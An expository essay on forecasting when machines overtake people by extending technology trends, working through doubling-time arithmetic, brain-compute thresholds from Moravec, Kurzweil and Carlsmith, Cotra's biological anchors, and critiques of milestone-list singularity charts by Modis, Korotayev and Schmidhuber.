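# Dating the point where machines overtake people by extending a technology trend

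## How a date is read off a trend line

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of some quantity, such as the speed of computers, and extends the curve beyond the last measurement. If the forecaster also names a level that the quantity must reach for some event to happen, the predicted date of the event is when the curve reaches that level. Firms and governments use the method for ordinary planning. Writers on computing have used it more ambitiously, to estimate when machines will overtake people.

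In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil stood by his earlier prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that nobody can tell its side of a text conversation from a person's. He also stood by his prediction that a transformation he calls the Singularity will come around 2045.

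Vinge based his range of dates "largely" on the trend in computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can never turn out wrong if it starts afresh each time it is repeated.

### What "obsolete" and "tipping point" have meant

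These authors were not all dating the same event. Good defined his machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and people would never need to invent anything again. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. These are different events, because people could lose control while they are still useful, or keep it after they have nothing left to contribute.

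Vinge described a third kind of obsolescence, in the labour market, where automation takes over increasingly high-level jobs until only a small and shrinking elite does truly productive work. He treated this as a sign that the singularity was approaching. The singularity itself was the creation of intelligence greater than ours, and he chose the name because existing models of the future would then have to be discarded. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expects people to merge with their machines rather than fall behind. His Singularity is a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.

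"Tipping point" is defined just as loosely. For Good and Vinge it is roughly the moment when machines start to improve machines. For Kurzweil it depends on the scale of computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, objects that he never explains why the tipping point should come at the enormous level of computing he picked and not much earlier. The date depends on which definition is used. Kurzweil's own two milestones, for example, are sixteen years apart.

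Forecasters cannot directly measure machines overtaking people, so they choose a measurable proxy, such as computing power per dollar, and a threshold, the level of the proxy that they take to mark the event. They then fit a curve to past measurements of the proxy and extend it into the future. This curve is the trend line, and the date it reaches the threshold is the crossing date.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

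Most of these forecasts assume exponential growth. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives a plain definition in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a university technology-policy blog: a quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to how big it already is. A bank account that pays 1% a year is an example, and so is an economy that grows by 3% a year. The speed of such growth has two equivalent descriptions, a percentage per year or a doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double. If g is the yearly growth rate, the doubling time D is

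D = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

The bank account doubles in about 70 years and the economy in about 23. Computing capacity that doubles every eighteen months, the version of Moore's law that Felten uses, grows by about 60% a year. In exponential growth D never changes, and that constancy makes the arithmetic of dates easy. If the quantity has the level y0 at the time t0, then at any other time t its level is

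y(t) = y0 × 2^((t − t0)/D).

People are bad at picturing exponential growth. Kurzweil tells a parable about a lake owner who watches for months while lily pads, which double every few days, cover less than 1% of his lake. He decides it is safe to go on holiday and returns a few weeks later to find the lake completely covered. Growing from 1/128 of the surface (about 0.8%) to all of it takes seven doublings, or 21 days if each takes three days.

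On ordinary graph paper the lily pads hug the bottom of the chart and then shoot up. A logarithmic scale removes the illusion. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides of the formula for y(t) shows what happens to an exponential:

log2 y(t) = log2 y0 + (t − t0)/D.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D, or one doubling every D years, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On the logarithmic chart, the line bends upward when the doubling time is getting shorter and downward when it is getting longer.

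Kurzweil's chart of the computing power a constant dollar buys, from 1939 to 2023, is roughly straight on this scale. The formula can also be used to check his figures. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the book as it did in 2005. The base-2 logarithm of 11,200 is about 13.5, so computing per dollar doubled about 13.5 times in 18 years. That is once every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he states elsewhere in the book.

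Some straight lines on logarithmic charts cannot validly be extended. In 2005 Kurzweil also published a chart of great events in evolution and technology, with logarithmic scales on both axes and the horizontal axis marked in years before the present. It shows the gaps between events shrinking along a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the right and found that it ran into the present day. Kevin Kelly pointed out in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due that year. The problem is the horizontal axis, whose marks run 1,000 years ago, 100 years ago, 10 years ago, 1 year ago and so on, without ever reaching today or any future date. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that extending that chart is invalid. He wrote that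 a straight line may be extended only if it plots the logarithm of the quantity against ordinary calendar time, and only if new technologies exist to continue the growth.

### Why an exponential has no knee

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where slow growth turns explosive, and he marked the knee on a diagram. The mathematics does not support this persuasive picture. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objected within months that an exponential curve is scale-free, so replotting it at a different scale moves the knee, which always appears near the right-hand edge.

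The point where an exponential curve seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a ten-year chart has to reach 1,024, and the curve stays in the lowest tenth of the chart until a little before year seven, where it seems to take off. A twenty-year chart of the same quantity has to reach about a million, so the curve stays in the lowest tenth until nearly year seventeen and looks flat at year seven. Whatever the chart's length, the apparent bend comes about 3.3 doublings before the end, because 3.3 doublings multiply the quantity by about ten.

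No point on an exponential curve is special, because 2^(t+s) = 2^s × 2^t. Moving s doublings along the curve has the same effect as multiplying the vertical scale by 2^s, so any stretch of the curve fits on top of any other after a change of units. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) explains that raising the scale of the vertical axis moves the curve's bend into the future, and lowering it moves the bend into the past. On a logarithmic chart, an exponential is a straight line and has no bend.

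Kurzweil has moved the knee of the curve later, as one would expect. In 2005 he thought it was beginning around then. In 2024 he wrote that the "sharply steepening part" of the curve had begun in the early 2020s.

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three doublings later took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far larger consequences. This seems right, but the importance of 10 million nodes depends on facts about society, such as how many people there are to connect, and not on the shape of the curve. Modis allows a knee in this sense, as the moment when growth begins to have a serious impact, and calls it "a subjective definition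 carrying large uncertainties". A tipping point is therefore a threshold that the forecaster has to justify on grounds outside the curve.

### The crossing date

Once the forecaster has a threshold C, the date follows in three steps. At the crossing date t* the quantity equals the threshold, so

C = y0 × 2^((t* − t0)/D).

Dividing by y0 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come:

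log2(C/y0) = (t* − t0)/D.

Multiplying by D and adding t0 gives the date:

t* = t0 + D × log2(C/y0).

The wait is the length of one doubling times the number of doublings needed. That number depends only on the ratio of C to y0, so overestimating both by the same factor does not change the date.

Suppose the threshold is a thousand times the present level. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97, so the quantity must double about ten times to reach it. Counting from 2026, that takes about 15 years (until 2041) if the doubling time is 1.5 years, about 20 years (until 2046) if it is 2 years, and about 30 years (until 2056) if it is 3 years.

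| Doubling time | 500-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 2,000-fold gap | Million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 13.4 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 29.9 |
| 2 years | 17.9 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 39.9 |
| 3 years | 26.9 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 59.8 |

Reading along a row shows how an error in the threshold changes the date. Doubling the gap from 1,000 to 2,000 adds one doubling time to the wait, and halving it takes one away. An error by the same factor in the present level moves the date by the same amount. An error by a factor of k moves the date by D × log2(k), whether the threshold is near or far. When the doubling time is short, even a large error in the threshold moves the date only a little. With one doubling every eighteen months, it would take an error of about a hundred-thousandfold to move the date by 25 years, the length of Vinge's window.

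A large enough error in the estimate of the hardware needed can still move the date by decades. Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers were from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand. Another minority thought single neurons might do far more than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. At eighteen months per doubling, hardware closes a thousandfold gap by about 2007 and a ten-billion-fold gap by about 2042. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years, a range that contains Vinge's own window. He added that if the high estimate was right, the hardware trend might level off first and machines might never overtake people.

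Each column shows that an error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same factor. If the true doubling time is twice the assumed one, a wait of 15 years becomes 30 and a wait of 30 becomes 60. Revisions of that size do happen. Modis recounts that the first version of Moore's law, in 1965, had the number of transistors on a chip doubling every year. David House of Intel later changed the doubling time to eighteen months, and in 1975 Gordon Moore himself changed it to two years. For a thousandfold gap, those doubling times give waits of 10, 15 and 20 years.

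If the threshold is n doublings away, an error of one part in n in the doubling time shifts the forecast date as much as a factor-of-two error in the threshold. With ten doublings to go, that is an error of 10% in the doubling time, and with twenty it is 5%. So the forecaster should worry mainly about the slope of the trend line when the threshold is distant, and mainly about whether the threshold is in the right place when it is close.

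### What the forecaster has to choose

The only difficult part of applying the formula is choosing its inputs. The forecaster first has to choose a proxy and a threshold, which fix the ratio C/y0 and determine which event is being dated. The next choice is the data window, the span of past measurements to fit. Its starting year is especially important because the doubling time is calculated from those measurements, so starting in a different year can change the doubling time.

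The formula holds only if the trend is exponential, with a constant doubling time. A logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, will cross the threshold later or never, and a hyperbolic curve, whose doublings keep getting shorter, will cross it sooner. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of trend extrapolation methods, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note that a forecast's success depends on picking a suitable curve.

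A single date also needs a range around it. To calculate one, the forecaster needs an error model, which describes how far the measurements scatter around the trend line and how the errors grow as the line gets longer. The last step is a test, for example fitting the curve to only the earlier measurements and checking how well it predicts the later ones. Published work often doesn't get this far. Tsai and colleagues read 327 articles on technology forecasting in full and found only 25 that described their technique clearly, stated their data and measures, and checked their forecasts against data held back from the fit.

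## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

Most of the classic forecasts use computing power per dollar as their proxy and the human brain as their threshold. Forecasters reason that a machine performing as many operations per second as a brain has the raw capacity to do what a brain does. No instrument measures a brain's operations per second, so forecasters must estimate it, and their estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

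### From the retina to 10^14

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with a part of the nervous system whose job engineers had already learned to imitate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated the retina as a device that checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

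100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 10^14 instructions per second.

The last multiplication is the least certain. Moravec's paper puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12. He scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. As a cross-check he used Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while working at about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The estimate implies an even match if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But the check adds little, because nobody has measured that fraction and Moravec only called it plausible.

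The date also depends on how much the machine may cost. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's threshold, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. So he set the price at $1,000 and predicted that home computers would reach the threshold before 2030. A drop from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or 14.3 doublings in computing power per dollar. If each doubling takes eighteen months, the lower price alone delays the date by about 21 years.

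Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his threshold rose. In 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s his figure was 10^13, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s it became 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. That last revision made the goal a hundred times harder, with ten times the power at a tenth of the price. The date hardly moved because newer data showed computing getting cheaper faster than he had assumed, so a forecast that looks stable may contain two large corrections that happen to cancel.

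### Kurzweil's two thresholds

Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay of 2001, counted the connections between neurons instead:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16.

He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, though in the same essay he wrote that personal computers would manage it by around 2020. In the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the year is still 2023, but the figure is 10^16, his estimate for reproducing what each region of the brain does. Simulating the individual neurons and connections in detail would take about 10^19.

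Kurzweil's 2001 threshold is 200 times Moravec's. Closing that gap takes 7.6 doublings of computing power, or about 11 years if each doubling takes 1.5 years and 19 years if each takes 2.5. Kurzweil still predicted an earlier date than Moravec because his trend line was steeper, with computing power doubling about every year by 2000 and the doubling time still shrinking. He also assumed that from 2000 onward the machines would use simpler calculations, suited to imitating neural connections and at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that this assumption brought the date forward by about six years.

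He argued that the exact threshold hardly matters, since even an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by relatively few years. His formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, S, makes this easy to test:

log10 S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil's curve reaches 10^14 in 2016, 10^16 in 2022 or 2023 and 10^19 in 2031. Thresholds that differ by a factor of 100,000 therefore give dates within 15 years of each other, and Kurzweil is right about his own curve. But with a steady doubling time of 2.5 years, the same range of thresholds gives dates spread over more than 41 years.

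The 2045 date uses a second, far higher threshold. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts reconstructed where the billion comes from. Ten billion human brains, at 10^16 calculations per second each, make 10^26 in total. On Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. One year's new machines then add up to 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all of humanity.

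Kurzweil did not think this change was profound enough to call the Singularity. He placed that in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's production would total 10^35. This last stretch is 30 doublings in perhaps 15 years, or one every six months. Even at one doubling a year, it would last into the 2060s. The dates are also slightly inconsistent, since the appendix has $1,000 buying that much computation around 2049. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold figure makes some sense as an upper bound, a time by which something disruptive should already have happened. I think the argument supports no more than that.

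### Thirteen doublings of honest disagreement

The most careful estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) measures computing power in FLOP/s, or basic arithmetic operations per second. His preferred method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do, and gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gave less weight to scaling up from one part, as Moravec did with the retina, because the retina may not be typical of the brain. A third method sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computation physically requires.

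Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's 10^16 both fall inside his main range. That range spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, which would take 20 years at 1.5 years per doubling and 33 years at 2.5. These are estimates of what would be enough, so a program that works differently from a brain might need much less.

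### Where computing per dollar stands

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calculated that the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers they handle. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI, that is about 9 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000.

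That is just short of Moravec's 10^14. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so in 1998 dollars the line has already crossed his threshold, within the decade he predicted. The comparison somewhat overstates what $1,000 buys, because Epoch AI used the chips' peak speeds and left out the cost of the rest of the server. Also, $1,000 buys only a small share of a chip that sells for $26,000 or more.

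In 2023, $1,000 did not buy the 10^16 computations per second that Kurzweil had predicted. Honigmann's review of his 2024 book in *The Spectator* gives 12 million computations per second per dollar for 2005 and 48 billion at the time of the review, or about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000. Applying the 11,200-fold improvement that Kurzweil reports to the 2005 figure gives 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. The hardware therefore fell short by a factor of between 75 and 200. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil also lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^14, a hundredfold reduction that is about as large as the shortfall. The change is defensible, because he had noted in 2005 that some estimates were a hundred times lower than his, but it also let him keep his date.

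Computing has continued to get cheaper, but more slowly than both men expected. Moravec thought performance was doubling every twelve months in the late 1990s. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to the data-centre chips that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for 2023 to 2025 is 1.7 years, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3. Epoch AI's older comparison, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, lists doubling times of 2.32 and 4.4 years.

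Starting from 9 × 10^13 at the end of 2025, the wait for $1,000 of chips to reach each threshold is as follows.

| Threshold (operations per second) | Wait at 1.7 years per doubling | Wait at 2.5 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | a few months | about half a year |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's "more likely than not") | 6 years | 9 years |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2005) | 12 years | 17 years |
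| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 17 years | 25 years |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil's detailed simulation) | 29 years | 42 years |

All of these waits are calculated on the assumption that arithmetic speed is the right thing to measure. Carlsmith warned that it is often not the bottleneck in practice, because a processor sits idle if memory cannot supply data fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which a dollar's worth of chip can move data to and from memory grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. At that rate, closing a hundredfold gap takes about 61 years, compared with 11 years at Epoch AI's rate for arithmetic.

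### The computer that trains and the computer that runs

Home computers with hardware at Moravec's threshold did not become artificial people. Kurzweil had written that such hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and that the software mattered even more. Much of that software has since arrived, but a $1,000 machine could not have produced it, because modern AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data and training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. A thousand dollars' worth of the chips sold at the end of 2025 would need 36 years at full speed to do that much computation.

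Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning and manufacturers to copy the results into cheap robots. But copying undermines his reason for the $1,000 limit, because a company that can sell a million copies of a trained mind can justify spending far more than $20 million on training it. According to Epoch AI, sales of AI chips were about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

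Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, changed the proxy accordingly. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" compared the total computation needed to train a transformative AI with the amount developers could afford each year. She set the threshold using six analogies with biology, or anchors, which Epoch AI describes in a guide to the report. One is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, while growing up. Another is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Three more are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network with the processing power of a brain, and they differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change to the system has helped. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the childhood anchor comes to about 10^28 operations and the three network anchors to about 10^32, 10^34 and 10^37. Cotra took a weighted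 average of the anchors, giving the childhood anchor a weight of only 5%.

The growth rate caused more of the forecast's error than the thresholds did, although the thresholds attracted most of the criticism. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared the forecast, which centred on the 2050s, with what had happened since. The model assumed that effective computation, meaning raw computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. Alexander counted about twelve orders of magnitude to cross, which takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Most of the error came from the estimate for algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Cotra had based that estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other input. When John Crox put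 the newer numbers into a later version of the model, it gave 2030. By contrast, dropping every anchor except the most plausible one hardly changed the result.

This fits the rule that the slope matters most when the threshold is distant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's verdict, arguing that estimating the computation required is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It points out that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced the anchors with his own estimates. The disagreement is hard to settle before machines overtake people. Part of Alexander's evidence that the anchors were about right is how far AI "subjectively feels like" it still has to go, which is a weak test.

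### Which event is the threshold for?

In 2022, Cotra also moved her own median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. The first reason she gave was that she had lowered the threshold, which brought the date forward without assuming faster chips. She had been picturing an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough, since such an AI could speed up the development of the remaining abilities.

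In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, she described her formal definition of transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI could outperform every scientist alive and still not meet this definition for years, if laws or a shortage of factories held the economy back.

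Surveys show how much the wording of a milestone can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date was 2116 when the question was whether machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job, and both questions asked what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to explain by the definitions alone, and people seem to imagine something different when they think about whole occupations.

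In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published answers to a narrower question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question was when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of past predictions, said 2047. The definition leaves out plumbers and surgeons and does not require the AI to be cheaper than the professional.

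Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree on the date. *AI Timelines*, a discussion among three forecasters, gives their median estimates of when it will be possible to automate 99% of the jobs now done fully remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI 40.

An AI may be able to do a job long before it can do it for less than a person's wage, and employers may keep the person even then. Moravec's forecast put about two decades between the first supercomputer that could match a brain and a home computer that could. Any delay after AI becomes cheaper than a person depends on law and preference, which chip prices don't measure. *Broad Timelines* allows that perhaps 1% of remote jobs will stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, and argues that this would not matter to the larger transformation. That seems reasonable for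 a forecast about the world as a whole, but a forecast of when people become obsolete in practice has to account for those jobs.

One recent definition avoids some of this trouble by basing the threshold on what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No one has to be fired for an AI to meet this threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether one has, so the forecasters still need a proxy, and they use the measured length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

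### Why forecasters still count operations

Before 1990, many researchers would have rejected this approach. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". A forecaster who agreed with him would have had no trend to extend. Chip prices at least have a record that others can check, and a forecast based on them can prove measurably wrong, as Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 did.

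Moravec's stronger argument was that hardware had been holding AI back. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines available to individual AI programs stayed at around a million instructions per second because budgets shrank as fast as prices, and progress was slow. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and within a decade programs were reading text and recognizing speech. Chess was an exception because it had attracted sponsors with large computers throughout, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years. This is only a correlation, and researchers were also learning better methods during this time. But Alexander's review of the years since 2020 also supports the argument, since much of the improvement came from building giant data centres.

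Those data centres also show why price alone was too narrow a proxy. Performance per dollar has lately grown by about 49% a year. Effective training computation, which also reflects larger budgets and better algorithms, has grown 10.7-fold a year, doubling every three and a half months. A forecaster in 2020 who predicted chip prices perfectly could still have expected AI to improve several times more slowly than it did.

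## Choosing the data and the year to start from

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (Adams, 1909), the American historian Henry Adams calculated that human thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He divided history into phases, each with its own form of thought. He borrowed a law of squares from physics, under which each phase moves at the square of the average speed of the phase before it and lasts the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted.

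Adams started from the Mechanical Phase, which he dated from 1600, the age of Galileo and Bacon, to 1900. In his scheme, the length of each phase in years was the square root of the length of the one before. The Religious Phase before the Mechanical should therefore have lasted 300², or 90,000, years. The Electric Phase after it would last √300 years, which he rounded to 17.5, ending in 1917, and the Ethereal Phase would last √17.5 years, or about four, ending in 1921. He then supposed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years. The Electric Phase would then last √400 = 20 years and the Ethereal Phase √20, or about 4.5, ending in about 2025.

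Adams called the effect of this change on the last term "negligible". The last phase grows by only about four months, but the date moves by more than a century. His text also allows for an extension of fifty years, or for a Mechanical Phase that had already ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, and the same rule gives a date for each.

| Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
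|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600–1950 | 18.7 years | 4.3 years | 1973 |
| 1600–2000 | 20 years | 4.5 years | about 2025 |

The starting year hardly matters. Beginning the Mechanical Phase in 1500 instead of 1600 moves the 1921 date by only three years. The result depends mainly on when the historian thinks the current era ended, because the rule puts the end of the series 20 to 25 years after that.

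The rule also depends on the unit of time. In months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600, the square root of which is 60 months, or five years, and the whole series ends in 1905. There is also no reason in the arithmetic for history to stop after the Ethereal Phase, since further square roots give more phases, the next about two years long and later ones approaching one year. Adams did have something like a measurement, since he estimated that the power at society's disposal had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. But doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth, which has no end date.

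### Milestones on a chart

Kurzweil's 2005 "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which Drum extended to the present day, uses many more events. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the earlier one happened. When an event is ten times more recent, the gap after it is about a tenth as long. Kurzweil's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite scientific papers for the dates, including work on traces of early life in Greenland rocks. A forecaster can use such papers to date the origin of life, but not to decide whether it belongs on the same list as the printing press.

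For other charts in the same chapter, Kurzweil took his milestones from Modis, who was unhappy with the result. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that he had collected fourteen lists of milestones, two of which were not independent of the rest. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Only one list covered everything from the big bang to the present with its own dates. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

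In his own analysis, first published in 2002, Modis pooled 302 events and took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, ending with the Internet and the human genome in 1995. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, the shorter the gap after a milestone, the larger the change it brought.

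Modis fitted two curves to these changes. An exponential put the next milestone in 2009 and the one after it in 2015, with infinite change by about 2023. A bell-shaped curve, which he preferred because he thinks all growth eventually levels off, put the next two in 2033 and 2078. The bell-shaped curve fitted slightly better, but he called that a weak argument and relied more on the fact that no obvious candidate for the next milestone had appeared by 2012.

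Modis (2025) has since updated the list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. The new list covers only human history, with 14 milestones since the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. But Modis notes that the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onward, largely determine the fit. The fit therefore depends mostly on little more than 500 years of data.

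### How two lists give 2027 and 2029

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev took the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used and fitted a different curve. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, divided one by each gap to get a rate, in milestones per year, and fitted the formula

rate = C / (t* − t),

where t is the date of a milestone and t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. The best fit had C = 2.05 and t* = 2029. He then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which gave C = 1.89 and t* = 2027.

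With C rounded to 2, the formula places every milestone halfway between the previous one and the final date, t*. Any single gap between milestones therefore gives an estimate of t*, which is the year the gap began plus twice its length. On Modis's list, the gap from the Renaissance (about 1461) to the Industrial Revolution (1775) gives 2089. The next gap, to modern physics (1900), gives 2025. The gap from there to nuclear energy and DNA (1950) gives 2000, and the one after that, to the Internet (1995), gives 2040. If AI counts as a milestone in 2023, the latest gap gives 2051.

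The fitted date of 2029 is therefore a compromise among a few recent gaps that imply dates decades apart. Older milestones barely affect the date, even though they span billions of years, because moving t* by twenty years changes the time between the invention of agriculture and t* by less than 0.2%.

Korotayev was struck that the formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in both lists. That fit is less impressive than it sounds because the rates span eight powers of ten, so a curve could miss every gap by a third and still account for more than 99% of the variation.

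### Why remembered events crowd toward the present

The main objection to these charts is that people remember recent events better than old ones. Suppose that important events have always happened at a steady rate, but that an event twice as old is half as likely to make the list. At age a, the list then contains k/a events per year, where k is a constant. Adding these up between two ages gives

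number of events = k × ln(a2/a1).

The number depends only on the ratio of the two ages. The list will therefore have as many events from between 100 and 200 years ago as from between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago. If it has one event for every doubling of age, the events will be about 100, 200, 400 and 800 years old, and so on. Each gap is then half the age of the event that begins it. If the historian draws up the list in year T, an event in year t has the age T − t, which means that

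gap = (T − t)/2, and rate = 2/(T − t).

This is Korotayev's formula, including his constant of about 2, except that the year the list was drawn up replaces the date of the singularity. A list drawn up in 1900 would give a singularity date of 1900, and one drawn up in 2000 would give 2000, even though history had never accelerated. Remembering more or fewer events per doubling of age changes the constant but not the date.

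In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) fitted the main chapters of history to intervals that halve each time and converge around 2040, but he gave reasons to doubt the pattern. He warned readers that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see the final date. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at Western printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If those intervals kept halving, they would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that such patterns may appear because societies, like individuals, devote equal amounts of memory to intervals that double in length the further back they go.

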